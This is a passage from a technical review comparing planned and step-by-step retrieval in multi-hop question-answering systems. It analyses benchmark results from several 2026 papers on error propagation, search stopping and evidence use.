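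In a separate test, two of these models ran their own searches after a wrong guess, worded as uncertain, had been placed in the conversation. The share of answers that repeated the guess rose from 2 to 10 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 percent for Nemotron. Yet accuracy fell only from 29 to 26 percent for Qwen3.5 and rose from 13 to 19 percent for Nemotron. The guess seems mostly to have replaced other wrong answers on these 100 very hard questions. Pagadala and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, so it remains unclear whether learning to search makes a model better at abandoning a wrong bridge entity.

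### Why a wrong entity looks well supported

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe the loop in a way that makes its weak point easy to find. The system has a memory *M*, which starts with the question. At each step *t*, the model reads *M*ₜ and chooses to search, reason, use another tool or stop. Whatever comes back, *o*ₜ, joins the memory:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ}

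In this basic form, nothing is removed from the memory, although some systems summarize or prune it. If the model concludes at step 1 that Deadbeat Darling performed *Darlings*, that conclusion stays in its input for every later query.

The search engine then ranks passages by their similarity to the latest query, not to the original question. A query about where Deadbeat Darling formed returns passages that answer it. None of them mentions the album, so they can't contradict the mistaken link to it. They are excellent evidence for the second hop but no evidence that the first hop was right, so the chain would look well documented to a reader who sees only the later searches.

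Long searches show the same pattern. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of browsing questions about Korea, describes agents that commit to a plausible entity before checking all the conditions in the question. They then keep their searches close to that entity and treat the unchecked conditions as satisfied. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from the players' scores and other details. The agent settled early on the final of the 2021 UK Championship. For a condition about the year the losing player turned professional, it used the year for Zhao Xintong, who had won that final. It never checked the scores and gave an answer based on the wrong match.

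The snooker question included conditions that the wrong match did not meet. The *Darlings* question has fewer conditions to check an answer against, so the agent would have to return to the first hop and ask again who performed the album.

Even when a search returns the correction, the agent may not read it. Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong guess in ten runs. The page with the right answer appeared in the search results in eight of them, but the agent opened it in only three. Nemotron repeated the guess in 21 runs, and its searches never returned that page. When Pagadala and colleagues then placed the page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36 to 46 percent of runs.

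*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a wrong result harms the next search. It tested a search model that builds each query from the question and the passages found so far. The next search succeeded 67 percent of the time when all of those passages were right, but only 26 percent of the time after one wrong passage. Harder questions could explain the drop, so the researchers deleted the wrong passages from 1,358 cases, and success rose from 20.8 to 32.1 percent. The wrong passages therefore accounted for 11.3 points, about a quarter of the gap between these cases and those with no mistakes. The rest must have other causes, such as harder questions or the absence of the passage the system should have found.

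This effect resembles self-conditioning, and training on flawed histories reduced it. The original search model, which had learned only from histories without mistakes, succeeded 26.1 percent of the time after one wrong passage. A version trained on its own flawed histories succeeded 33.5 percent of the time. Success after a clean history rose by less than two percentage points.

Simple correlations suggest much larger effects. In *QREF* (2026), agents answered correctly in 11 of 41 runs with no ineffective group of queries, and in 16 of 259 runs with at least one. But hard questions lead to both ineffective queries and wrong answers, and longer runs have more chances to include an ineffective query.

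### Losing track and drifting

A tracking error occurs when the system has found a fact but fails to use it. On the *Darlings* question, Kang and Li's run of IRCoT had all three necessary passages in its prompt and wrote that the band was based in Toronto. It then followed a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia and answered with the Philadelphia terminal. A better query would not have helped, because every search had succeeded and every bridge entity was correct. A fixed plan with "Toronto" written into its last step would probably have avoided this mistake.

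A system can overlook relevant information more easily as it collects more passages. Kang and Li tested this on 92 MuSiQue questions for which one search can be enough. Retrieving ten passages instead of five raised the share of questions with all the needed passages from 62 to 88 percent, but accuracy rose only from 62 to 63 percent. When they removed the irrelevant passages from the ten, accuracy rose to 79.3 percent.

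Some failures with complete evidence, however, are not tracking errors. In *DetouR* (2026), more than half of search agents' wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA came when the context contained every needed page. With such contexts, the model's exact match was 43.8 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 51.3 percent on HotpotQA. With only the needed pages, it scored 48.8 and 57.3 percent, so irrelevant pages seem to explain only five or six percentage points. Most of the remaining failures would have happened even with perfect searching, and some may be correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

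Drift is a different fault, in which the system has the right entity but asks for the wrong fact about it, as when Self-Ask searched for Felix Salten's birthplace instead of his home city. *K-BrowseComp* describes a related problem in questions that move between kinds of entity, such as from a region to an institution to a song. If the agent loses track of which role each result plays, a better-known entity can replace the one it needs. One agent combined clues about an award, an event, a university and a cheer song into a single broad query. It then followed a prominent university song and returned a phrase from the wrong institution.

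### Repeating a search and stopping at the wrong time

Yao and colleagues describe a frequent error pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions and cannot get out of the loop. This may happen because the growing memory contains the model's last query, and the model tends to continue patterns in its context. Simple software can catch exact repeats. Kang and Li's system compares each new sub-question with a list of earlier ones, ignoring differences in formatting, and asks the model for another if it finds a match. It doesn't catch a repeated search that is worded differently.

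Step-by-step retrieval requires deciding when there is enough evidence to stop. A fixed plan mostly avoids this problem because it ends after its last step.

Many agents stop too late. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that after six agents first retrieved a needed document, 58 to 74 percent of their later search episodes added no new evidence. Some of that searching was reasonable, because one document rarely completes a chain. Pagadala and colleagues found a clearer failure when they gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start of each run. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 81 percent of the time.

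Rewarding only the final answer seems to encourage extra searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a reward and found that the share of redundant searches, made when the model already had enough evidence, rose throughout training and approached 50 percent. When they added a fixed penalty for each search, the model also stopped making searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed after about 250 training steps. Their method penalizes searches only in runs that end in a correct answer. If the model can answer the question from memory, the method penalizes every search. Otherwise, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest needed in any correct attempt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 48.7 percent accuracy over seven benchmarks with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9 percent and 1.25 searches for Search-R1.

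Stopping too early can be just as harmful on longer chains. In the same tests, Search-R1 averaged only 1.38 searches per MuSiQue question, although each question has at least two hops, and it answered 16.8 percent correctly. StepSearch, another trained system, averaged 2.27 searches and answered 26.2 percent correctly. The systems differ in other ways, and a model can sometimes recall a hop from memory, but an average below two suggests that Search-R1 often answered before finishing the chain.

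Sometimes the software causes the early stop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces poor results on multi-hop questions, at first blamed on the model, to a limit on turns. Raising the limit to four turns increased multi-hop accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In other cases the model stops before finishing the reasoning. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that quit after 13 queries without an answer because it kept looking for a ready-made total instead of working one out from the evidence it had already found.

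### What loop depth added in a 7B pipeline

Shaikh (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, tried to measure how much repeated searching contributes by removing one part of a pipeline at a time. The pipeline used Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 HotpotQA questions in the distractor setting. It works in four stages:

1. The model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. For each sub-question, a rule chooses between keyword search, search by meaning and a combination of the two.
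3. A second, smaller model picks the best five of the 20 passages found, and the system adds them to the evidence.
4. After the last sub-question, or after five searches, the language model answers from all the evidence.

The pipeline that Shaikh calls agentic is closer to a parse-once pipeline. It writes all the sub-questions at the start and doesn't call the language model between searches, so it can't put the answer to one sub-question into the next.

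| Version | Searches | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, original question | 1 | 43.1% |
| Loop limited to one step | 1 | 46.1% |
| Loop limited to two steps | up to 2 | 52.9% |
| Loop limited to three steps | up to 3 | 53.2% |
| Full pipeline | up to 5 | 53.2% |
| Full pipeline without decomposition | 1 | 51.9% |

Going from one step to two added 6.8 points, and further steps added almost nothing. This is expected on HotpotQA, where most questions need two facts. Shaikh concludes that repeated searching is the main reason the pipeline beats the baseline.

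The last row, however, suggests that most of the pipeline's advantage comes from something other than decomposition or repeated searches, perhaps from better selection of passages. Shaikh notes that removing decomposition also removed the loop, which works through the list of sub-questions. The system therefore searched only once, with the original question. Yet this version scored only 1.4 points below the full pipeline and still beat the baseline by 8.8 points.

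The one-step loop did so badly because it searched only for the first sub-question, while the version without decomposition searched for the whole question. The 7.1-point gap between the one-step loop and the full pipeline therefore comes mostly from abandoning the plan after its first step. Compared with searching once for the whole question, decomposition and repeated searching together gained 1.4 points and took more than twice as long per question (5.6 seconds instead of 2.5).

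Neither figure measures the value of choosing each search after reading the last result, because no version of the pipeline did that. HotpotQA's distractor setting also makes a single search much more likely to succeed than it would be on MuSiQue.

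## Fixed plans and step-by-step search compared on the same model

Kang and Li compared their own system, DeFT-RAG, with 13 baselines. One of these, LogicRAG, plans its sub-questions in advance, while two others, IRCoT and Self-Ask, choose each search after reading the last result. All the systems answered the same 1,000 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, and used the same embedding model to match queries to passages. The baselines retrieved five passages per search. Kang and Li ran every system on the same language model, once with gpt-4o-mini and once with the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose reasoning mode they turned off. The table gives model-judged accuracy.

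| Model | System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | One search | 41.2% | 65.9% | 79.9% | 62.3% |
| | LogicRAG (planned) | 49.5% | 77.2% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| | IRCoT (step by step) | 51.0% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| | Self-Ask (step by step) | 50.0% | 84.9% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | One search | 39.7% | 67.0% | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| | LogicRAG (planned) | 52.9% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
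| | IRCoT (step by step) | 48.6% | 79.9% | 84.3% | 70.9% |
| | Self-Ask (step by step) | 54.6% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 72.2% |

On MuSiQue, the three systems are within 1.5 points of each other with gpt-4o-mini. With Qwen3.6 the spread is six points, but LogicRAG scores between the two step-by-step systems. Averaged over the benchmarks, LogicRAG ranks last with gpt-4o-mini and first with Qwen3.6. Chance can produce a gap of about three points between two systems on 1,000 questions, so many of these differences are too small to rank the systems. If the timing of the plan had a large effect on final answers, LogicRAG should have scored consistently above or below both step-by-step systems with both models, at least on MuSiQue.

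The largest gap in favour of step-by-step search is Self-Ask's 7.7-point lead over LogicRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA with gpt-4o-mini, as scored by the judge. The two systems are nearly tied on the other two measures, with 58.9 and 58.6 percent on exact match and 69.5 and 69.4 on F1. The judge may still be right to accept more of Self-Ask's answers.

Hi-Q was the best baseline on MuSiQue, scoring 57.7 percent with gpt-4o-mini and 58.3 percent with Qwen3.6. It rewrites its sub-questions as answers arrive, so it combines features of fixed plans and step-by-step search.

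These comparisons are between complete systems, and each baseline kept its own published settings, such as the length of the text chunks it searches. Such settings can matter more than the design. Chen and colleagues, who built LogicRAG, had tested it with gpt-4o-mini on the same MuSiQue questions and got 37.5 percent, 12 points less than Kang and Li. They used a smaller embedding model and three passages per search instead of five. They also used a different judge, which may explain part of the difference. But the gap was even larger for the single-search system, which used five passages in both papers and scored 23.6 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests and 41.2 percent in Kang and Li's.

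### Finding more of the evidence without answering more questions

Kang and Li also checked how often the model received every passage that MuSiQue marks as necessary, and the designs differed widely. The figures are for gpt-4o-mini, and the last column gives the average amount of retrieved text the model received per question.

| System | Full chain, 2 hops | Full chain, 3 hops | Full chain, 4 hops | Words of passages |
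|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| LogicRAG | 59% | 19% | 2% | 750 |
| IRCoT | 76% | 37% | 7% | 780 |
| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

Self-Ask's lead over LogicRAG may come partly from reading more than three times as much text. That can't explain IRCoT's lead, because IRCoT read about as much as LogicRAG. The gap between IRCoT and LogicRAG widens as the chain grows. LogicRAG covered 78 percent as many two-hop chains as IRCoT, 51 percent as many three-hop chains and 29 percent as many four-hop chains. Mistakes that spread from one search to the next would produce this pattern, which is the best sign in the evaluation that a plan made in advance loses more of the evidence than step-by-step search. However, LogicRAG merges some sub-questions into one query and sometimes stops early on long questions, and both would lower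 its coverage even if its plan were perfect.

Surprisingly, this large difference in evidence made no difference to accuracy. A rough calculation helps explain why. In MuSiQue's validation set, the source of these questions, about 52 percent of questions have two hops, 31 percent have three and 17 percent have four. If the 1,000 questions have the same mix, LogicRAG had the full chain for about 37 percent of them, IRCoT for 52 percent and Self-Ask for 58 percent.

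LogicRAG answered 49.5 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have answered at least 12 percent of all questions correctly without the full chain. The model can supply some facts itself, since gpt-4o-mini answered 23.9 percent of the questions without any search. A passage that MuSiQue doesn't mark may also contain the same fact as one it does. Some questions can also be answered without getting every step right. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LogicRAG had to find the month when "Tripartite discussions" began between Britain, France and a third country. The question identifies the third country indirectly, through the Warsaw Pact and "the nation called the nobilities commonwealth". LogicRAG mistook that nation, Poland, for the Soviet Union but still gave the right answer, June. The words "Tripartite", "Britain" and "France" are probably enough to find the right passage.

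Self-Ask, by contrast, had the full chain for about 58 percent of questions but answered only 50 percent correctly, so it failed on at least 8 percent of all questions despite having every passage it needed. The share is probably higher, since some of its correct answers will have come from memory too. So step-by-step search seems to have found more of the evidence but wasted much of that advantage when reading it, as IRCoT did when it lost track of Toronto.

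### What DeFT-RAG adds to the step-by-step loop

DeFT-RAG is itself a step-by-step system, and it had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue it scored 62.9 percent with gpt-4o-mini and 63.6 with Qwen3.6. It works as follows:

1. Search with the original question and retrieve ten passages. A small decision model, which only answers yes-or-no questions, judges whether they contain all the necessary evidence. If so, the main model answers at once.
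2. Otherwise, the main model writes one sub-question that names everything it asks about, such as "In which city is the headquarters of Sazerac Company located?"
3. Search with the sub-question and retrieve ten passages. The decision model keeps the relevant ones, up to five, and the main model answers from those.
4. Add the sub-question and its answer to a table. The decision model judges whether the table is enough to answer the original question.
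5. If it is, the main model answers from the table alone. If not, return to step 2, up to six times. If the system runs out of steps, it searches again with the original question and answers from the relevant passages.

DeFT-RAG beats Self-Ask by 12.9 points on MuSiQue with gpt-4o-mini, although both write one sub-question at a time. Kang and Li credit much of DeFT-RAG's success to this approach, which leaves no bridge entity to guess. But by the same rough calculation as before, DeFT-RAG had the full chain for about 57 percent of questions and Self-Ask for about 58 percent, so most of DeFT-RAG's lead must come from making better use of the evidence. It gave the model 390 words of passages per question, compared with 2,590 for Self-Ask.

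The decision model accounts for some of this. When Kang and Li stopped it from selecting passages and supplied the top five instead, accuracy on 300 questions per benchmark fell by 2.3 points on MuSiQue, 3.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA. Only the HotpotQA drop was statistically significant. They had also trained the decision model on 48,036 examples from the three benchmarks' training sets, while the baselines had no such training. With an untrained decision model, accuracy on 300 MuSiQue questions was 58.7 percent instead of 62.3.

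The untrained version still seems to beat LogicRAG, IRCoT and Self-Ask by around eight points, although their scores are for all 1,000 questions. The lead could come from the table of short answers, the wording of the sub-questions or the untrained decision model. Kang and Li didn't test a version of DeFT-RAG that wrote all its sub-questions at the start and kept everything else the same, which would have separated the effect of adaptivity from the effects of the other parts.

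Smaller choices also favour the new system. Its prompts include advice suited to these benchmarks, such as asking for dates of birth when a question compares ages. A keyword rule stops it from answering questions about grandparents and in-laws in one step. Kang and Li chose one threshold using some of the test questions, though moving it changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

One example shows how much the quality of each step matters within the same design. The question asked when the first black mayor was elected in the city where Barton Premium Blend's manufacturer has its headquarters. DeFT-RAG asked for the manufacturer (Sazerac Company), then its city (New Orleans), then the date (the 1970s). Self-Ask also writes one question at a time, but it combined two hops in its first search by asking for the city of "Barton Premium Blend's manufacturer". This led it to Bardstown, Kentucky,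 and it ended without an answer.

DeFT-RAG can also store its answers and reuse them for later questions, though Kang and Li turned this off in the main tests. Reuse can spread errors, since a wrong stored answer can lead to a wrong answer to someone else's question. To limit this risk, they allow reuse only when the decision model has at least 80 percent confidence that two sub-questions mean the same thing. In a run over 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the system took 23.1 percent of its sub-question answers from storage, and accuracy did not fall.

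### Changing how the sub-questions get written

Lee and Lim (2026) came closer to the missing test in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*. They took one simple retrieval pipeline with gpt-4o-mini and changed only how it wrote its sub-questions. The table gives F1 on 200 questions per benchmark.

| How the pipeline writes sub-questions | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
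| All at once, with no access to answers | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| All at once, then rewritten to add missing entities | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, except for comparison questions | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

On MuSiQue, writing the sub-questions one at a time scores 10.5 points higher than writing them all at once. But the all-at-once plan in the first row is unusually weak, because its later sub-questions refer to earlier answers with words like "he" or "that city", and nothing replaces those words with names before the search. Adding the missing names recovers 6.0 of the 10.5 points, even though the pipeline still writes all the sub-questions at once.

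That leaves a 4.4-point advantage for waiting for each answer before writing the next sub-question, and even this may be too high. The second row uses the rewriting method of ChainRAG, a 2025 system whose developers reported that it recovers the right entity only 79.3 percent of the time on average. Software that fills in a numbered blank, as ReWOO's does, never skips the substitution. Lee and Lim also note that ChainRAG assumes two-hop questions. If the second row kept that assumption, some of its plans for MuSiQue were too short. The gap could also be due to chance, since the test used only 200 questions.

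Even the version in the third row isn't fully adaptive. After reading the question, the model predicts how many sub-questions it will need and doesn't revise that number later.

The same paper has evidence for planning early. In the third version, the model writes all the sub-questions at once if a question names the things to compare, as in "Who is older, A or B?", and one at a time otherwise. When Lee and Lim made it write them one at a time for every question, its score dropped notably on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 82 of the 200 questions were comparisons. The score barely changed on MuSiQue, which has no comparisons, and changed little on HotpotQA.

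The first and third versions treat comparison questions the same way, so the 5.2-point difference between them on 2WikiMultiHopQA should come almost entirely from the other 118 questions. On those, writing one sub-question at a time would add about nine points.

### A fixed plan that keeps several candidate answers

*PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur et al., 2026) compared a planned system with step-by-step ones and found that the planned system performed much better. Before anyone asks Panini a question, a language model turns each document into short questions and answers, such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" with the answer Honolulu. Panini then searches these pairs instead of passages.

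When a question arrives, GPT-4o breaks it down once. No language model writes any further queries. For "When did Lothair II's mother die?", the plan is to find the mother and then her date of death. The first search returns more than one candidate, and Panini keeps up to five. A reranking model scores each result for relevance, and a chain's score is the geometric mean of its hops:

score = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

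Ermengarde of Tours scores 0.92 on the first hop and Ermengarde of Hesbaye 0.78. Their second hops score 0.94 and 0.93, so the chains score √(0.92 × 0.94) = 0.93 and √(0.78 × 0.93) = 0.85. The system gives the best chains to the model that writes the answer. If the right mother had ranked second after the first hop, the system would still have had her chain after the second hop.

The table compares F1 scores. Search-R1 is the 7-billion-parameter model trained to search step by step.

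| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT, keyword search | 44.2 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| Search-R1, keyword search | 41.1 | 64.9 | 68.6 |
| Search-R1, search by meaning | 45.1 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Search-R1, Panini's memory and indexes | 46.6 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Panini, one candidate per hop | 44.6 | 67.3 | not tested |
| Panini, five candidates per hop | 52.3 | 72.4 | 71.9 |

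Panini outscores the published version of Search-R1 by 11.2 points on MuSiQue. The lead falls to 5.7 points when Search-R1 is given the same memory and indexes as Panini, so about half of it came from what the systems searched. Search-R1 had also learned to search ordinary passages, and Rajesh and colleagues did not retrain it to search question-and-answer pairs.

Panini's remaining lead seems to depend on keeping several candidates per hop. With only one, it scores 2 points below the improved Search-R1 on MuSiQue and about the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Keeping three gives most of the benefit, with scores of 52.3 on MuSiQue and 72.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Extra candidates also give the answering model more evidence, so not all of the gain comes from recovering from a wrong first choice. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that PDRR, another planned system, improved when it kept a second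 candidate.

Panini's planner, GPT-4o, is much stronger than the model behind Search-R1, but that probably isn't the main reason Panini did better. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the plans and another wrote the answers, and Panini still scored 52.4 on MuSiQue and 70.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. However, this small planner had been trained on 1,780 MuSiQue questions with decompositions that GPT-5 wrote and people checked. The reranking model matters far more than the planner. Without it, Panini's F1 on MuSiQue falls from 52.3 to 18.4, a bigger change than any difference between designs in this literature.

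Extra candidates don't help when the plan is wrong. One question depended on the country where a language is "co-official". The plan left out the "co-" and looked for the country where the language is official. This led to a different country, which the later hops then used.

### A correct plan helps newer models less

The models in these comparisons are mostly small or old, and the benefit of a plan may depend on the model. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models answered from memory, without a search engine. The researchers prepared a plan for every question and checked it by hand, so bad planning should not have affected the results.

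Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, with the whole plan and all the sub-questions in a single call, and with a separate call for each sub-question. In the separate calls, software inserted the earlier answers into the next sub-question, but the model saw neither the original question nor the earlier steps. The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets for five of the models, with the change in points for each kind of plan.

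| Model | Direct answer | Whole plan in one call | One sub-question per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

A correct plan adds about 11 points for the two open models and almost nothing for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already do the necessary steps internally. This is plausible because GPT-5.1 reasons before answering even without a plan in the prompt. The weaker models also had more to gain from the worked examples, which were included in the prompt with the whole plan but not in the direct prompt.

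All three stronger models did worse on average with separate calls. GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on MuSiQue with separate calls but gained 0.4 when given the whole plan in one call. A likely reason is that the model can't check the name it receives in a separate call against the original question. The models may also have reached some correct direct answers through shortcuts that separate calls remove.

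The plans may have contributed too. In one example, the question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, but the last step of the plan is to find the northernmost *city*. A model can change the answer from the city to its country only if it has the original question, which a separate call doesn't include.

Both kinds of plan in this study are fixed, so the study doesn't compare planning early with planning late. It suggests that how much information an executor has may matter as much as when the plan is made. It also gives a reason not to assume that LogicRAG's results with gpt-4o-mini would carry over to current models. However, about two thirds of the failures were gaps in knowledge, where the direct and planned answers were both wrong. A system needs to search to answer those questions, and a plan could still help a strong model by directing the search.

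On MuSiQue, flagging questions as unreliable when GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its answer with the whole plan detected errors with an F1 of 0.66. Asking the model whether it was sure had an F1 of 0.38.

### When a plan should beat a loop

A simple calculation shows why comparisons can favor either design. The numbers are invented for illustration, and none of these papers measured them.

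Suppose a question has *n* hops. A planner writes the whole plan correctly with probability *s*, and the system then carries out each hop correctly with probability *p*. A step-by-step loop chooses each next question correctly with probability *d* and carries it out with the same probability *p*. If all these events are independent and neither system repairs a mistake:

- the plan succeeds with probability *s* × *p*^*n*
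- the loop succeeds with probability (*d* × *p*)^*n*

The factor *p*^*n* appears in both success rates, so the plan succeeds more often than the loop whenever *s* is greater than *d*^*n*. With *d* = 0.97 and three hops, the break-even value of *s* is 0.97³ ≈ 0.913, so a planner that gets 95 percent of plans right is above it. If *p* = 0.9, the plan succeeds 69 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.9³) and the loop 67 percent ((0.9 × 0.97)³).

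If the loop repairs half of its failed steps, its chance of getting through a step rises from 0.873 to 0.9365, and its chance of answering the question rises to 82 percent. That looks much better than a plan that repairs nothing, but a planned system can also retry a failed search or keep a second candidate. If it repairs half of its execution errors, each hop succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the system answers the whole question 81 percent of the time. When a test lets only one system recover from errors, the difference in scores will mostly reflect that recovery.

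With these numbers, the two designs succeed equally often when each repairs about 41 percent of its failures. Above that repair rate, the loop succeeds more often because it can also repair a badly chosen question. The plan's success rate can never exceed *s*, or 95 percent, however well the system executes it.

The break-even point falls from 0.941 for two hops to 0.885 for four, but this doesn't necessarily favour planning on long questions, because longer plans are also harder to write. If the planner gets each of its *n* steps right with probability *c*, then *s* = *c*^*n* and the rule becomes *c* > *d*, whatever the length. The choice then depends on whether a model is more likely to write a given step correctly before or after reading the earlier results.

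## Step-by-step retrieval compared with perfect evidence given all at once

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave language models every correct passage at the start, which removed the risk of retrieval errors. The same models answered more questions correctly when they searched for the evidence step by step. This is surprising if step-by-step retrieval amplifies early mistakes, but the result needs careful interpretation because the two conditions differ in more than the timing of the evidence.

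### The benchmark and the three conditions

In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) used ChemKGMultiHopQA, a set of 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops that they built mostly automatically. They extracted substances and the relations between them from the introductions of papers on ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and joined them into a graph. They then took paths through the graph in which each link came from a different text. A language model wrote a question for each link, and another model merged these into one question.

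One question asks which process uses a certain substance as a non-gaseous substitute for carbon monoxide, and describes the substance as the simplest carboxylic acid and a product of carbon dioxide. The solver has to identify the bridge entity, formic acid, and then find that carbonylation reactions use it this way. However, the passage about carbonylation shares much of its wording with the question, so a search could probably find it without identifying formic acid. An early mistake on questions like this would do less harm than on MuSiQue.

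Astaraki and colleagues tested every model in three conditions:

- No context: the model answers from memory.
- Perfect evidence: the model receives all the passages behind the question in one prompt, with no irrelevant ones, and can't search.
- Loop: the model searches for its own evidence, up to five times.

The loop works as follows:

1. Search with the original question and retrieve ten passages of up to 220 words each.
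2. The model writes a partial answer, which states what it has established so far.
3. The model either writes a query for the next missing fact or stops.
4. After each new search, the model reads all ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier search, and its previous queries and partial answers. It then returns to step 2.
5. When the model stops, it answers using only the passages in front of it.

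After five searches, the model has 10 + (2 × 4) = 18 passages in its prompt instead of 50. The partial answers carry earlier findings forward, much like the table of short answers in DeFT-RAG. On the carbonylation question, the first partial answer might be that the substance is formic acid, and the model could then search for the process that uses formic acid in place of carbon monoxide.

### Eleven models, all better in the loop

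The table gives accuracy, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice because the researchers tested it with and without thinking. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

| Model | No context | Perfect evidence | Loop | Gain from perfect evidence to loop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 16.9 |
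| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% | 16.4 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.3% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 9.2 |
| GLM 4.6 (thinking) | 35.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 6.2 |
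| Grok 4 Fast (thinking) | 40.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 5.4 |
| Average | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% | 11.8 |

Every model scored higher with step-by-step retrieval than with perfect evidence given all at once, by an average of 15.4 points for the four ordinary models and 9.7 for the seven thinking models. Astaraki and colleagues conclude that staged retrieval often matters more than ideal evidence. They say it keeps the model's attention on a small amount of useful text, lets the model correct an early wrong idea, and bases each search on the model's reasoning so far.

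The output lengths suggest a simpler explanation. With perfect evidence, GPT-4o wrote 10 tokens on average, only enough for an answer, so it had to connect up to four hops without writing anything down. In the loop it wrote 449 tokens, because each step requires a partial answer and a query. The loop therefore gave GPT-4o both staged evidence and a chance to reason in writing.

### Reasoning step by step over the perfect evidence

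To separate these two effects, Astaraki and colleagues ran a control with three of the eleven configurations. They again gave the model all the correct passages at once, but prompted it to split the question into an ordered list of single-hop sub-questions, answer each from the passages, check the quotations it had used, and only then give a final answer.

| Model | Perfect evidence | Perfect evidence with step-by-step reasoning | Loop |
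|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o's gain from the loop splits into two parts:

25.6 = (78.1 − 56.3) + (82.0 − 78.1) ≈ 21.8 + 3.9

About 85 percent of the gain comes from reasoning before answering, which leaves about 4 points for staged retrieval. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning prompt accounts for 13.3 of the 16.4 points without thinking and 10.0 of the 12.8 points with thinking, leaving about 3 points in each case. With 1,186 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points, although all three gaps favour staged retrieval.

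The gain for Claude with thinking is surprising because that model already reasoned before answering in the plain condition. Telling it to break the question down and quote evidence for each part must have added something that thinking alone did not. Astaraki and colleagues did not run the control on the other thinking models. If those models respond as Claude did, most of their gains also come from the instructions.

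Astaraki and colleagues accept that structured reasoning is important, but they take the remaining gap as evidence that the key advantage comes from coordinating retrieval with reasoning. However, in the three configurations they tested, that coordination accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain.

Even those 3 or 4 points may have other causes. The judge accepts a long answer as long as it explicitly names the expected substance. The control asked for a concise final answer, while answers from the loop could include explanations, so a loop answer that mentioned several candidates was more likely to pass. One-hop questions, which have no chain for staged retrieval to help with, give another reason for doubt. There were eight that none of the eleven models could answer from perfect evidence, yet each one-hop question was answered by at least one model in the loop. The extra passages,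 the extra reasoning or the more generous scoring must explain those eight.

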